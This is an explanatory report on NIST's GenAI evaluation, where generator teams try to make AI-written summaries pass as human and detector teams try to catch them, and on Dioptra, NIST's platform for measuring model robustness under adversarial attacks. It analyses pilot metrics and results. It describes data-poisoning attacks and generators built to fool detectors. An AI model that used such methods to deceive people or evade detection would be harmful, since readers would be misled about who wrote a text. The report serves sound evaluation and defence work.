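# NIST GenAI and Dioptra: two US government programs for testing AI

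## What are NIST GenAI and Dioptra, and how do they relate to NIST's AI guidance?

NIST GenAI and Dioptra are two programs for testing artificial intelligence at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. NIST GenAI is a recurring public evaluation in which some teams use AI to produce content that might pass as human work, and others try to tell which content came from AI. Dioptra is free software for running repeatable tests on AI models, especially tests of how well they withstand attacks. The two programs have little in common beyond their timing. NIST launched GenAI in April 2024 and released version 1.0.0 of Dioptra that July, each in a batch of announcements responding to the same executive order.

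A team can enter GenAI as a generator, a detector or both. A generator is an AI system, or the team entering it, that produces content meant to pass as human-made. A detector, which NIST also calls a "discriminator", judges whether content came from AI. NIST sets the task, scores the entries and publishes the results. The 2024 pilot task was to summarise sets of articles; later challenges include images and code. NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program (GenAI)* (2025) places the program in the Technology Test and Evaluation Division of its Information Technology Laboratory. The official report on the pilot, *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025), credits the laboratory's Information Access Division instead. These appear to be one division under two names, since the old division's web address now leads to NIST's *Technology Test and Evaluation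 Division*. The division has run community evaluations like GenAI for decades, in fields such as search and language technology.

Dioptra is software that users install and run themselves, with no entrants or schedule. A user chooses a model and an adversarial attack (a deliberate manipulation of a model's inputs, training data or queries to make it fail or reveal information), then measures how much worse the model performs. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* gives the example of an adversary who adds bad data to a training set so that the model learns to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. The software comes from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a NIST centre for applied security work, whose staff presented it in a public seminar as the centre's own platform. Much of the work came from outside NIST. *Dioptra Test Platform*, the software's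 entry in NIST's data catalogue, lists 15 authors, of whom four are from NIST and 11 are from the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government.

No name appears on both that list and the GenAI pilot report. NIST's website for its AI challenges lists GenAI and two other evaluation programs, but not Dioptra. NIST suggests Dioptra as a common platform for participants in "evaluations and challenges", which is roughly what GenAI needs. But GenAI has its own platform for registration, submission and scoring, which Iyer and colleagues describe in the pilot report.

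### A measurement agency and its voluntary framework

NIST does not regulate anybody. CounselStack's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a repost of the official agency description, gives the outline: a nonregulatory agency inside the Commerce Department, founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, with a mission to promote measurement science, standards and technology. It cannot order a company to test a model or pull a bad one off the market. What it can do is work out how to measure something and publish the method. It has done this for automated systems since the late 1960s, when it began evaluating fingerprint identification, as the agency recounts in NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation*. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI, of which more below.)

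NIST's main guidance on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), released in January 2023. It divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies and who is responsible for what. Map means working out where a system will operate and what could go wrong there. Measure means assessing, analysing and tracking those risks, and Manage means deciding what to do about them. The framework also lists what makes AI trustworthy. A system should work correctly and consistently, avoid causing harm, withstand attacks and recover from them, and protect people's privacy. People should be able to explain how it works and what it outputs, someone should be accountable for it, and it should treat people fairly, which includes managing harmful bias.

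All of this is voluntary, and so is the Playbook, a companion that suggests actions for every subcategory of the four functions. NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them.

The AI Resource Center (AIRC), which NIST announced in March 2023 as a "one-stop-shop" for documents and toolkits, is the website where NIST keeps this material. It holds the text of the framework, the Playbook, a roadmap of further work, example use cases, a glossary, technical reports, and "crosswalks" that map the AI RMF to other frameworks and international standards. A newer part, the Metrology Center, is a catalogue of ways to measure AI systems. Each entry gives a definition, the trustworthy characteristic it relates to, the stage of a system's life when it applies, and references. Outsiders can propose entries through GitHub, and reviews are public.

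### What the AI Resource Center has on either program

The pages a visitor would probably check first show little connection between NIST's AI guidance and either GenAI or Dioptra. The NIST home page for the AIRC doesn't mention either program, and the NIST site menu has no entry for them. Neither is named in *About the Center*, where NIST promises that the site will eventually offer software tools and a "metrics hub". The Metrology Center appears to be that hub, and Dioptra seems an obvious candidate for the tools.

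The home page features the pilot report (NIST AI 700-2) of a sister program, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which combines data from expert annotators and human testers. The page leaves out the GenAI pilot report (NIST AI 700-1).

The Metrology Center comes closest to Dioptra's subject. NIST defines "Change in Performance Accuracy" there as the difference in a system's accuracy between clean and adversarial inputs, and one version of "Attack Success Rate" as the percentage of adversarial inputs that the system misclassifies. Dioptra users look for measurements like these. The entries from "Adversariality" to "Decision Set Overlap" do not mention Dioptra in their definitions or references, but many also have lists of tools that could include it. The GenAI report could likewise be among the technical reports. NIST states that inclusion in the Metrology Center does not imply endorsement.

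Someone who comes to the AIRC to put the framework into practice could easily leave without learning that NIST has free software for part of the job. The OECD's *Dioptra*, an entry in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, links the software to the AI RMF more clearly than the AIRC's front pages do. Those pages show what their editors chose to feature, which is not evidence of a policy, and NIST promotes both programs elsewhere.

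### Where each program touches the guidance

NIST explicitly links Dioptra to one part of its AI guidance. In its catalogue entry, NIST writes that the software "supports the Measure function" by helping users assess, analyse and track identified AI risks. Users must still decide which risks matter before the test and how to respond afterwards. Suppose a company has a model that reads road signs. Under Map, the company works out that someone might tamper with the signs or with the training data. It can then use Dioptra to measure how far accuracy falls under a given kind of tampering. Under Manage, it uses that figure to decide whether to retrain the model, restrict it or accept the risk.

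Dioptra also doesn't cover all of Measure equally. NIST describes it as a platform for assessing all the trustworthy characteristics, but according to the NCCoE's seminar notice, the immediate focus had been security and resilience, and users could add measurements of other characteristics. A company worried about unfair lending decisions could use Dioptra to organise its experiments, but would probably have to supply much of the measurement itself.

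GenAI's link is looser, and runs through a different document. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, or NIST AI 100-4, is a survey of technical ways to make it clearer where digital content came from. "Synthetic" here means created or altered by AI. According to the Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden’s Executive Order*, it covers methods for detecting, authenticating and labelling such content, including digital watermarks and metadata that record an item's origin. Iyer and colleagues, citing NIST's work on synthetic content as background to the pilot, sort detection into three approaches:

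- looking for provenance data, such as a watermark or metadata
- automated detection, which examines the content itself for inconsistencies
- human-assisted detection, for instance by asking an expert in the field

The pilot bears on automated detection. A detector received a summary and had to judge whether a person or an AI system had written it. The results are therefore evidence on how well one of the three approaches works, for one kind of text, and they leave open whether watermarks survive editing or whether experts do better than software. (An image watermark challenge, which NIST scheduled for October 2026, moves the program towards the first approach.)

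GenAI also has a connection to the AI RMF, though readers have to infer it. NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the framework, lists the production of mis- and disinformation among its 12 risks. An organisation that buys a detector to address that risk needs to know how often detectors fail, and GenAI produces such figures. But the framework's Measure function calls for testing the organisation's own system in its own setting, which GenAI does not do. A company can use Dioptra to carry out part of the framework and consult GenAI's published results as evidence.

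None of the guidance requires anyone to use either program, since the AI RMF and its Playbook are entirely voluntary. Section 4.1 of the 2023 executive order did require NIST to help make testing environments available, and NIST offered Dioptra in response. The July 2024 announcement says only that the software "could" help government agencies and small and medium-sized businesses, for example by checking a developer's claims about how well its system performs.

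### From the 2023 executive order to "super intelligence"

President Biden signed that order, on the "safe, secure and trustworthy" development of AI, on October 30, 2023. It gave NIST 270 days to complete much of its assigned work. NIST delivered the work in two batches, on April 29, 2024, just after the 180-day mark, and on July 26, the 270th day.

| Item | April 29, 2024 | July 26, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
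| NIST GenAI | launched | – |
| Dioptra | – | released |
| Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | draft: 13 risks, more than 400 actions | final: 12 risks, just over 200 actions |
| Secure software practices for generative AI (SP 800-218A) | draft | final |
| Plan for global engagement on AI standards (NIST AI 100-5) | draft | final |
| Reducing risks from synthetic content (NIST AI 100-4) | draft | not in this batch |
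| Managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models (NIST AI 800-1) | – | first draft |

GenAI was a new program, which the Commerce Department presented as part of NIST's response to the order. Dioptra was already a few years old, and the order gave it a deadline and some publicity. Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues wrote a user guide to it, *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (2021), more than two years before Biden signed the order. According to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*, a NIST spokesperson said that open-source development began in 2022 and that the software stayed in an alpha "pre-release" state until July 2024.

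President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. That ended the instruction behind both programs, but NIST kept its authority to run them. The agency's general mission long predates the order, and NIST also cites the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and Trump's Executive Order 14179 of 2025 as bases for its AI work.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute, a body inside NIST that worked on the risks of advanced models, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI stayed within NIST and became industry's main point of contact for testing commercial AI (NIST, 2025). Neither GenAI nor Dioptra had belonged to the institute. The closest tie was a statement in the April 2024 announcement that GenAI would help inform the institute's work. The GenAI pilot report came out the same month as the change to CAISI.

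In May 2026 NIST also renamed the institute's partner body, a group of about 280 organisations, from the AI Safety Institute Consortium to the NIST AI Consortium, and gave it a greater focus on innovation and adoption. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* treats this as another step away from "safety", and adds that NIST had never disclosed what the consortium had been doing. One of the consortium's six new task groups supports ARIA, but none has GenAI or Dioptra in its title or published description.

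On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST announces in *SI Research, Measurement, and Standards Division* that it is updating its communications to match, and CAISI has become NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Elsewhere the term usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, and federal agencies have adopted it unevenly, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST's own usage is also inconsistent, since the Metrology Center's page has an "SI Resource Center (AIRC)" at the top and invites submissions of "AI metrics" a few lines down. On the GenAI site, NIST now calls generators "generative super intelligence", though they are the same kind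 of system as before.

Both programs have continued through these changes. NIST lists GenAI's 2026 text and image watermark challenges as ongoing, with launch dates in October, after the vocabulary order. Dioptra remains available in NIST's data catalogue, which links to the source code on GitHub. Because the code is open, anyone who had built on it could have kept using their copy regardless of what the government did.

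## How does NIST GenAI measure whether AI text passes as human?

In the 2024 text pilot, AI text passed as human if software could not tell it from human text. NIST collected summaries by AI systems and by people, had competing detectors score them all, and calculated how well the scores separated the two groups. Human readers' opinions did not count towards the pilot's published scores, although in a July 2024 webinar NIST described surveys of human judges as part of the wider program.

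### The task

According to Iyer and colleagues, a generator received a topic and about 25 newswire articles, and had to write a fluent, well-organised summary that answered the questions in the topic. The imagined reader was a supervisory analyst who needed the summary to make a decision. The process had to be fully automatic, and NIST rejected any summary over 250 words.

NIST also compared each summary with its source articles and screened it for toxic language. Neither check counts toward the measures of whether a text passes as human, so a poor summary could still score very well on them.

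The task is much older than the pilot. Iyer and colleagues trace the articles to the website of the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of summarisation contests that NIST began in 2001. The 2007 contest is very likely the source of the human summaries too. NIST's *DUC 2007 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* has nearly the same instructions as the pilot, and both have 45 topics, 25 articles per topic, a 250-word limit and four human summaries per topic. An example topic in Dang's (2007) *Document Understanding Conference DUC 2007* covers which countries had signed the treaty banning land mines, which had refused and why, and how well the treaty had worked. Ten NIST assessors wrote the human summaries for the 2007 contest.

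If the pilot reused those summaries, NIST could be sure that humans wrote them, because ChatGPT didn't exist in 2007. But the pilot's "human writing" would then come from ten people following one set of instructions, about news from 1996 to 2000. The summaries had probably also circulated among researchers, so some detectors might have been trained on them. NIST expected the 2007 entrants to be able to score extra results themselves, which requires human summaries for comparison.

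Detectors received the summaries without the articles, so they couldn't check a summary against its sources. They gave each summary a detection score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the text is more likely to be AI-generated.

NIST (2024) set further rules for detector teams in its evaluation plan. Nobody on a team could read or label the test texts. Teams had to finish all training and tuning before running the test. A detector had to score each text independently, so it could not compare several summaries of the same topic. Each team could submit once every 24 hours. Teams never saw the right answers, but they saw their scores on a leaderboard, so they had some room to improve by trial and error.

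### Rounds and test sets

In its FAQ for entrants, NIST (2024) calls the design "cat-and-mouse". Both sides use the results of one round to improve before the next. The pilot had two rounds for generators and three for detectors, in this order:

1. NIST produced AI summaries itself for test set 1, and detectors scored them alongside human summaries.
2. Generator teams submitted summaries on 10 topics. NIST added these to test set 2 for the second detector round.
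3. Generator teams submitted summaries on all 45 topics, which went into test set 3 for the third detector round.

The extra detector round was possible because NIST supplied its own baselines, standard systems to compare entrants with. The baseline generators were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The baseline detectors were RADAR-Vicuna-7B, a version of the open language model Vicuna adapted to recognise AI text, and a classifier built on RoBERTa, an older language model. NIST ran a baseline detector on each generator entry and showed the results on the generators' leaderboard, so generator teams had some feedback before any rival detector was run on their entries.

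| | Test set 1 | Test set 2 | Test set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 10 | 25 | 45 |
| Human summaries | 40 | 100 | 180 |
| GPT-3.5 summaries | 24 | 60 | 108 |
| GPT-4 summaries | 40 | 100 | 180 |
| Generator teams' summaries | 0 | 270 | 1,215 |
| All AI summaries | 64 | 430 | 1,503 |
| Total | 104 | 530 | 1,683 |

Each later set contains the earlier ones. By the third round, detector teams had already run their systems on 100 of the 180 human summaries and 430 of the 1,503 AI summaries. This makes a rise in scores between rounds harder to interpret, because a team could have kept whichever version of its system did best on the repeated texts. Each later set also included summaries from new generators, so the sets differed in more than difficulty.

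The GPT-4 baseline covers all 45 topics, but the GPT-3.5 baseline covers only 27 because that model could not process 25 long articles at once. A difference between the two models' scores could therefore come partly from the difference in topics.

### Ranking and calibration

NIST's main measure of a detector is the AUC, short for "area under the ROC curve". The curve shows what happens as the user moves the cutoff above which a text counts as AI-generated. At each cutoff, it plots the share of AI texts that the detector catches against the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. The area under the curve has a simpler meaning, which *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for AI-text detectors, uses as its definition: the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. To calculate it, compare every AI text with every human text:

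AUC = (pairs where the AI text scores higher + half the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5. NIST calculates a separate AUC for every pairing of a generator entry with a detector entry, except when both come from the same team. Entries from the first generator round had only ten summaries each. A detector's score on a single summary could therefore move the AUC by as much as 0.1, so small differences between these entries mean little.

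The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. To measure whether the scores themselves are any good, NIST uses the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between a score and the right answer (1 for AI, 0 for human). It calculates this separately for the two kinds of text. With p as the detection score:

- BrierT = the sum of (1 − p)² over the AI texts ÷ the number of AI texts
- BrierN = the sum of p² over the human texts ÷ the number of human texts

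The T stands for "targets", the AI texts that a detector is meant to find, and the N for "nontargets". Both run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

In an invented example, a detector gives three AI texts scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two human texts scores of 0.5 and 0.2. Matching each AI text with each human text makes six pairs. The AI text scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. BrierT is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.153, and BrierN is (0.25 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.145.

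Now divide every score by ten:

| | AI texts | Human texts | AUC | BrierT | BrierN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| Divided by ten | 0.09, 0.07, 0.04 | 0.05, 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.001 |

The order is the same, so the AUC is too. But anyone who reads 0.09 as a 9% chance of AI authorship will conclude the first text is human, and at a cutoff of 0.5 the detector flags none of the AI texts. Its scores are badly calibrated, meaning they don't work as probabilities. A user who knew this could fix the problem by moving the cutoff, so it makes sense to measure ranking and calibration separately.

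Keeping BrierT and BrierN separate also prevents the proportion of AI to human texts from distorting the result. AI texts make up 89% of test set 3, so a single average would mostly reflect performance on them. When NIST combines the two scores, it normally weights them equally.

None of these measures determines where to put the cutoff. The right choice depends on the use, according to *DACTYL* (2025), a dataset of AI texts for testing detectors. A company filtering AI text out of its training data can tolerate many false alarms, but a plagiarism checker can't. NIST asked detector teams to put their recommended cutoff in the name of the file they submitted, but the AUC and Brier scores do not use it.

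A detector can also have a decent AUC and still be useless for accusing anybody. According to *ARB*, some detectors with a fair AUC catch almost no AI texts when the cutoff is strict enough to flag only 1% of human texts. NIST's leaderboard included a similar measure, but at a much looser 10%. If a university checked 1,000 honest essays, a 1% rate would produce 10 false accusations and a 10% rate would produce 100.

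### Two ways for a generator to succeed

Iyer and colleagues let generators pursue either of two aims. The first is to produce text indistinguishable from human writing, so that it gets the same spread of detection scores as human text and the AUC is close to 0.5. The second is to mislead detectors into giving AI text lower scores than human text, in which case the AUC falls below 0.5 and BrierT approaches 1. NIST is interested in the first because it wants to know how far people can trust AI with work that humans usually do. The second matters for security because an adversary would want to mislead detectors.

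In their slides for the pilot's workshop, *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results*, Lee and Iyer (2025) add a practical reason for generator teams to aim for low scores. A team supplies only the AI texts in the comparison, so it can try to lower their scores but can't control how detectors score the human texts.

Both AUC and BrierT can be hard to interpret. If a detector gives every human text 0.5, half of the AI texts 0.1 and the other half 0.9, its AUC is 0.5, but a user who sets the cutoff at 0.8 will catch half the AI texts without flagging any human texts. A detector with an AUC far below 0.5 also separates the two kinds of text, and reversing its scores turns an AUC of 0.1 into 0.9. A BrierT near 1 might reflect the detector more than the generator, as the example with scores divided by ten shows.

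NIST has since moved towards the first aim. In its plan for the 2026 text challenge, NIST (2026) values indistinguishability above completely fooling a detector, and calls text that rates as more human than human writing "an artifact of over-deception". But on the challenge's web page, *GenAI*, NIST still counts any AUC of 0.5 or below as a success.

### When a detector wins

For the workshop, Lee and Iyer reduced each pairing to a win or a loss. A detector wins against a generator if its AUC is above 0.5 and its BrierT is below 0.25. A detector that scores every text 0.5 would get a BrierT of exactly (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, which is why that is the threshold. In the invented example, the original detector wins and the one with scores divided by ten loses.

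This is a low bar, because an AUC of 0.51 is hardly better than guessing and BrierN isn't part of the rule. A detector that gives every AI text a score of 0.99 and every human text 0.98 would have an AUC of 1 and a BrierT of 0.0001, so it would beat every generator. At a cutoff of 0.5, it would also label every human text as AI. The win rate doesn't measure this error, which is the one to worry about for most people who might buy a detector.

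The later report by Iyer and colleagues has a better test for the first round, selecting detectors with an AUC of at least 0.9 and both Brier scores at or below 0.25. The 0.99-and-0.98 detector would fail this test. The pilot's win rates are best read alongside BrierN.

### What the design leaves out

The pilot treats every text as either fully human or fully AI. *2024 NIST Generative AI (GenAI)* (Lee, Awad and colleagues, 2024), the specification for generator teams, excludes cases where a person uses AI to rephrase, correct or edit. This made the right answers clear, but a lot of real writing now mixes human and AI work. The pilot doesn't show how a detector would classify a student's own essay after an AI had corrected the grammar.

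NIST also did not measure whether the text was true. A generator that invented a signatory to the land mine treaty would score no worse on AUC or BrierT, provided the sentence sounded human. In the webinar, NIST said later stages would test first whether readers believe a text and then perhaps whether it is factual.

The pilot tested short news summaries, and Lee and Iyer warn that its results carry over to real use only as far as the test sets resemble it. Essays and chat messages differ from news summaries in many ways, and length alone can make a big difference. In *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), a detector called Binoculars, with its cutoff set on texts of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), flagged 29% of 10-token human texts as AI-written. Another method flagged only 1%, so no simple correction works for every detector.

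According to the FAQ, bias and fairness are outside the program's scope at this stage. This omission matters because there is evidence that detectors are biased against people writing in English as a second language, which could lead to false accusations. The pilot can't show whether its detectors have this bias, because its human-written summaries came from only a handful of NIST assessors.

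## What did the GenAI pilot find, and what has the program done since?

### Who took part

Far more people signed up for the pilot than took part in it. Lee and Iyer count 172 registrants from 83 organisations. Six teams submitted as generators and 11 as detectors, and four teams did both. Three generator teams came back for their second round. Eight detector teams entered the second round and six entered the third.

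The pilot received 48 valid generator submissions and 348 valid detector submissions, including one from NIST's baseline detector. Each submission is the output of one version of a system on a whole test set, so one team could enter dozens. One company made 12 of the 27 generator submissions in the first round and at least 17 of the 21 in the second.

NIST calls that company 87a8c. For each team, NIST has published only a code and whether the team came from academia, industry or government, so nobody outside NIST can tell whether a bad score belongs to a popular commercial detector or a side project. Iyer and colleagues also don't say which language models the teams used to write their summaries. At the pilot's workshop, Lee and Iyer said that having more "frontier" developers and models, meaning the most advanced ones, would help.

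### Wins, losses and a very wide spread

Under the workshop's win rule (AUC above 0.5, BrierT below 0.25), the detectors' overall win rate rose in each round:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector teams (without NIST) | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Detector submissions | 50 | 137 | 161 |
| Share from team 18126 | 16% | 34% | 57% |
| Share from teams 18126, 29d48 and 804fe | 46% | 92% | 93% |
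| Detector win rate | 52% | 56% | 76% |

In round 1, which had only NIST's two baseline generators, 52% means 52 wins in 100 pairings. Results varied widely around that average, even within a single team. Submission 12 from the academic team 6655b had a perfect AUC of 1.000 against GPT-4. The same team's submission 15 gave practically every text, human or AI, a score of zero. It had an AUC of 0.48 against GPT-3.5 and a BrierT of 1.0, the worst possible.

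Iyer and colleagues list 12 round-1 submissions against GPT-3.5 and 16 against GPT-4 that passed their stricter test, which also limits BrierN. Nine on each list come from the academic team 804fe. All 12 on the GPT-3.5 list had a higher AUC against GPT-4, so text from the more advanced model was, if anything, easier to detect. This is weak evidence against the common assumption that text from a better model must be harder to detect, because the GPT-3.5 summaries covered only six of the ten topics, and NIST found no statistically significant difference between the two models across all 50 submissions.

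By round 3, the result depended heavily on which detector met which generator. (The report's list of the best pairings has its detector and generator submission numbers in the wrong columns. It gives 397 as a generator, for example, but the appendix assigns that number to detector team 18126. The table below corrects this.)

| Detector submission | Generator submission | AUC | BrierT |
|---|---|---|---|
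| 397 (team 18126) | 193 (team 87a8c) | 0.997 | 0.000 |
| 397 (team 18126) | 111 (team 87a8c) | 0.497 | 1.000 |
| 417 (team 804fe) | 114 (team aa872) | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 417 (team 804fe) | 67 (team 87a8c) | 0.401 | 0.994 |
| 346 (team 29d48) | 114 (team aa872) | 0.414 | 1.000 |

Detector 417 caught everything generator 114 produced, while detector 346 caught none of it. A buyer who tested either detector on only one generator would badly misjudge the detector.

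Detector 397 almost certainly gave only yes-or-no answers, and it caught every summary from seven of 87a8c's generators and none from two others. Suppose it gave a score of 1 to one of the 180 human summaries and 0 to the other 179. If it also gave 1 to every summary from some generator, each AI text would score higher than 179 human texts and tie with one, for an AUC of 179.5/180 = 0.9972. If it gave 0 to every summary from another generator, each AI text would tie with 179 human texts and score lower than one, for an AUC of 89.5/180 = 0.4972. BrierN would be 1/180 = 0.0056. All three match the published figures to four decimal places.

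Lee and Iyer conclude that detectors did well against all but "a handful" of generator submissions. In the final report, Iyer and colleagues are less positive, writing that some generators could deceive most detectors and some detectors could catch nearly every generator. These descriptions are compatible, but each of the six generator teams, and GPT-4, had at least one submission that at least one round-3 detector missed almost entirely.

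### Did the detectors improve?

NIST thinks detectors generally got better from round 1 to round 3. Iyer and colleagues plot the AUC scores from each round and find more of them close to 1 in round 2 than in round 1, and more again in round 3. They take this as a sign of improvement but note that the test sets differed. They leave the tracking of individual systems to a later publication.

One problem with this reading is that some of the new generators in round 3 seem to have been easier to catch, which would raise the win rate even if no detector changed. Test set 3 had 50 generator submissions, including the two baselines, and about a third were new entries from the company 87a8c. Detector 409, from the company b3cd9, was nearly perfect against 12 of 87a8c's 17 newer entries but against only one of the 12 older ones. Similarly, the seven 87a8c generators that detector 397 caught were all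 new, and the two it missed were both old.

The pooled figures also give more weight to teams that submit more often. Team 18126 made 92 of the 161 submissions in round 3, so the round-3 results are largely one company's results. Some submissions hardly count as separate systems, such as four from 6655b that have identical scores, to four decimal places, against both of the generators for which the report lists them. Lee and Iyer say that some were not "real" submissions, and mention one that gave every text a score of 1. Such a submission has an AUC of exactly 0.5 and loses every pairing. If round 1 had a larger share of these than round 3, that would also have raised the win rate.

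Dropouts look like less of a problem. The average would have risen if the weak teams had left, but the five teams that left varied in strength. Against GPT-4, one submission from team 993ad did worse than guessing, while teams 0dea0 and 9de37 had AUCs of 0.985 and 0.987.

The best evidence for real improvement comes from b3cd9, which submitted only once per round, so it could not pick its best version by trial and error within a round. Against GPT-4, its AUC rose from 0.938 in round 1 to 0.997 in round 3, while its BrierT fell from 0.049 to 0.0001 and its BrierN from 0.074 to 0.006. Both rounds used the same AI model and the same kind of human texts, but round 3 had 45 topics instead of ten. This is about as close to a like-for-like comparison as the published figures allow, although by round 3 the company had already run its detector on many of the same texts, without knowing the answers.

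Other teams did not improve as steadily. One of Team 18126's submissions scored an AUC of 0.900 against GPT-4 in round 1, and another scored 0.464 in round 3. The team made 92 entries, so it was probably experimenting, which may explain the low score.

So at least one detector got much better, and others may have too, but the rise from 52% to 76% doesn't measure how much they improved. Lee and Iyer told the workshop that they were presenting only descriptive statistics, and that serious conclusions would have to account for uncertainty. They gave no error bars. Ordinary ones would be misleading anyway, because the thousands of pairings are between near-copies of a few systems and so aren't independent tests.

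### False accusations

The win rule doesn't count BrierN, so some of the detectors behind the 76% may have constantly labeled human summaries as AI-written. Iyer and colleagues found round-1 submissions with a BrierN close to 1, which means the detectors gave human summaries a very high probability of being AI-written. They consider any score above 0.25 poorly calibrated, and a number of submissions exceeded that.

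Even a detector that passed the stricter test could wrongly flag many people's writing as AI. Team 18126's submission 21 was listed as a good performer against GPT-4, with an AUC of 0.900, a BrierT of 0.000 and a BrierN of 0.204. Those scores are consistent with a detector that caught every GPT-4 summary but also labelled about eight of the 40 human summaries as AI. A 20% rate of false accusations would make it unsuitable for any school.

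Detector 397 is at the other extreme, with apparently one false accusation in 180 human-written texts. That is too few texts to be sure its true rate is so low. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 3%, or 30 false accusations per 1,000 human-written texts, and it applies only to texts like those in the test. Detector 397 also missed all the text from some generators. A user who wants few false accusations may have to accept letting a lot of AI text through.

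### Old models

The last detector submissions came in on January 27, 2025. The two models NIST is known to have used, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, are now several generations old. The pilot doesn't directly measure how well detectors handle text from current models.

The pilot's trends don't reliably show whether detection has become harder. GPT-4 was no harder to catch than GPT-3.5, and 87a8c's newer systems were easier to catch than its older ones, even though Iyer and colleagues write that generative models often improve faster than detectors. Detection may depend a great deal on how a team prompts or edits its model, as well as on which model it uses.

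The outside studies *ARB* and *How Short Is Too Short?* show how much a detector's usefulness can depend on the cutoff and the length of the text. Someone choosing a detector today needs its error rates at the intended cutoff, on text from recent models and on the kind of writing it will check, but the pilot provides none of these.

### The image and code pilots

NIST extended the program to images in 2025. The *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Generators*, by Awad, Iyer and colleagues, asked generator teams to turn written descriptions into realistic pictures and detector teams to judge whether each picture came from AI. As in the text pilot, the plan covers only fully AI-generated content, not human-made pictures touched up with AI. NIST's *GenAI Image Discriminators Evalplan* promised a public leaderboard, with test images from the generator teams and from NIST. NIST does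 not appear to have published a report of the results.

In the code pilot, which began in July 2025, an AI system reads a description of a simple Python function and writes unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the function works. NIST (2025) pairs each task with one correct program and two faulty ones. The tests should accept the correct program and catch the faulty ones. This pilot has no detectors, and no system tries to pass as human.

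For each task, every team had to use a fixed prompt from NIST and one to nine of its own. This makes it possible to separate the quality of the model from the quality of the prompt. Between the rounds, NIST rewrote some of the task descriptions because they left the correct output unclear for unusual inputs. Clear descriptions matter a lot in a test about catching errors, because it's unfair to mark an answer wrong when the task doesn't specify the correct output.

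The scoreboard's error-finding columns count only the programs for which a system wrote correct tests. A system that wrote correct tests for a few easy programs and failed on all the rest could therefore still score 100% in those columns.

The second round closed on March 6, 2026, and NIST scheduled preliminary results for the following week. As of April, it had not set a workshop date, and there seems to be no published report on this pilot. The text pilot is still the only part of GenAI with a full public analysis.

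### The 2026 challenges

The new text challenge is much more ambitious than the pilot. It began as the "2025" challenge in NIST's *GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan*, which was revised in February 2026. The challenge adds a third kind of team, the prompters, who write instructions for the generators' AI systems. For each topic, a prompter writes one prompt meant to produce an accurate text and another meant to produce a misleading but believable one. NIST justifies the misleading texts as training data for detectors that could recognise such material.

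Besides judging whether a text came from AI, detectors must predict its believability, which is the share of the general public that would believe its main message. Scores run from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). NIST plans to check these predictions against human readers' judgments.

NIST has given two incompatible definitions of success at this task. In the February plan, a good detector gives low believability scores to inaccurate or misleading content. On the challenge's web page, a good detector gives scores that match what people believe. A false health tip that 80% of readers would believe should score 0.8 by the web page's definition, but low by the plan's. The web page's definition makes more sense, because the plan's would turn a prediction about readers into a fact-check. NIST said it would finalise the plan after talking to the registered teams, so it may still resolve the conflict.

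Several other changes address weaknesses of the pilot:

- Generator and detector teams hand over their software, and NIST runs it on its own servers. Detector teams never receive the test texts, so they can't study them or tune their systems on them.
- NIST will set a maximum number of submissions at the start, which should prevent one team from supplying most of the data.
- Teams must describe how their systems work, and NIST's report will name the teams.
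- Approved systems can call on commercial models through NIST. The plan gives OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as examples.

The last of these could bring current leading models into the test even if their developers never enter. However, NIST reserves the right to keep the full test set secret afterwards, and outsiders couldn't repeat the analysis without it.

The challenge is well behind schedule. In February, NIST expected to finish the second and final phase on October 30, 2026. The dry run, a rehearsal on sample data, was originally due in May. By mid-year NIST had moved it to September and October and no longer gave dates for either phase. In late October, NIST listed the challenge as launched and "ongoing", but also said that dry-run submissions would be available "soon", so the real test had not begun.

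The image watermark challenge, which will test both embedding a watermark in an image and detecting it afterwards, was at an even earlier stage. NIST listed it as ongoing too, but had not yet published the evaluation plan, which sets out the rules for teams. NIST also plans a new image challenge and its first audio challenge, both with generators and detectors, but has not announced dates for either.

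## How does Dioptra test an AI model, and who uses it?

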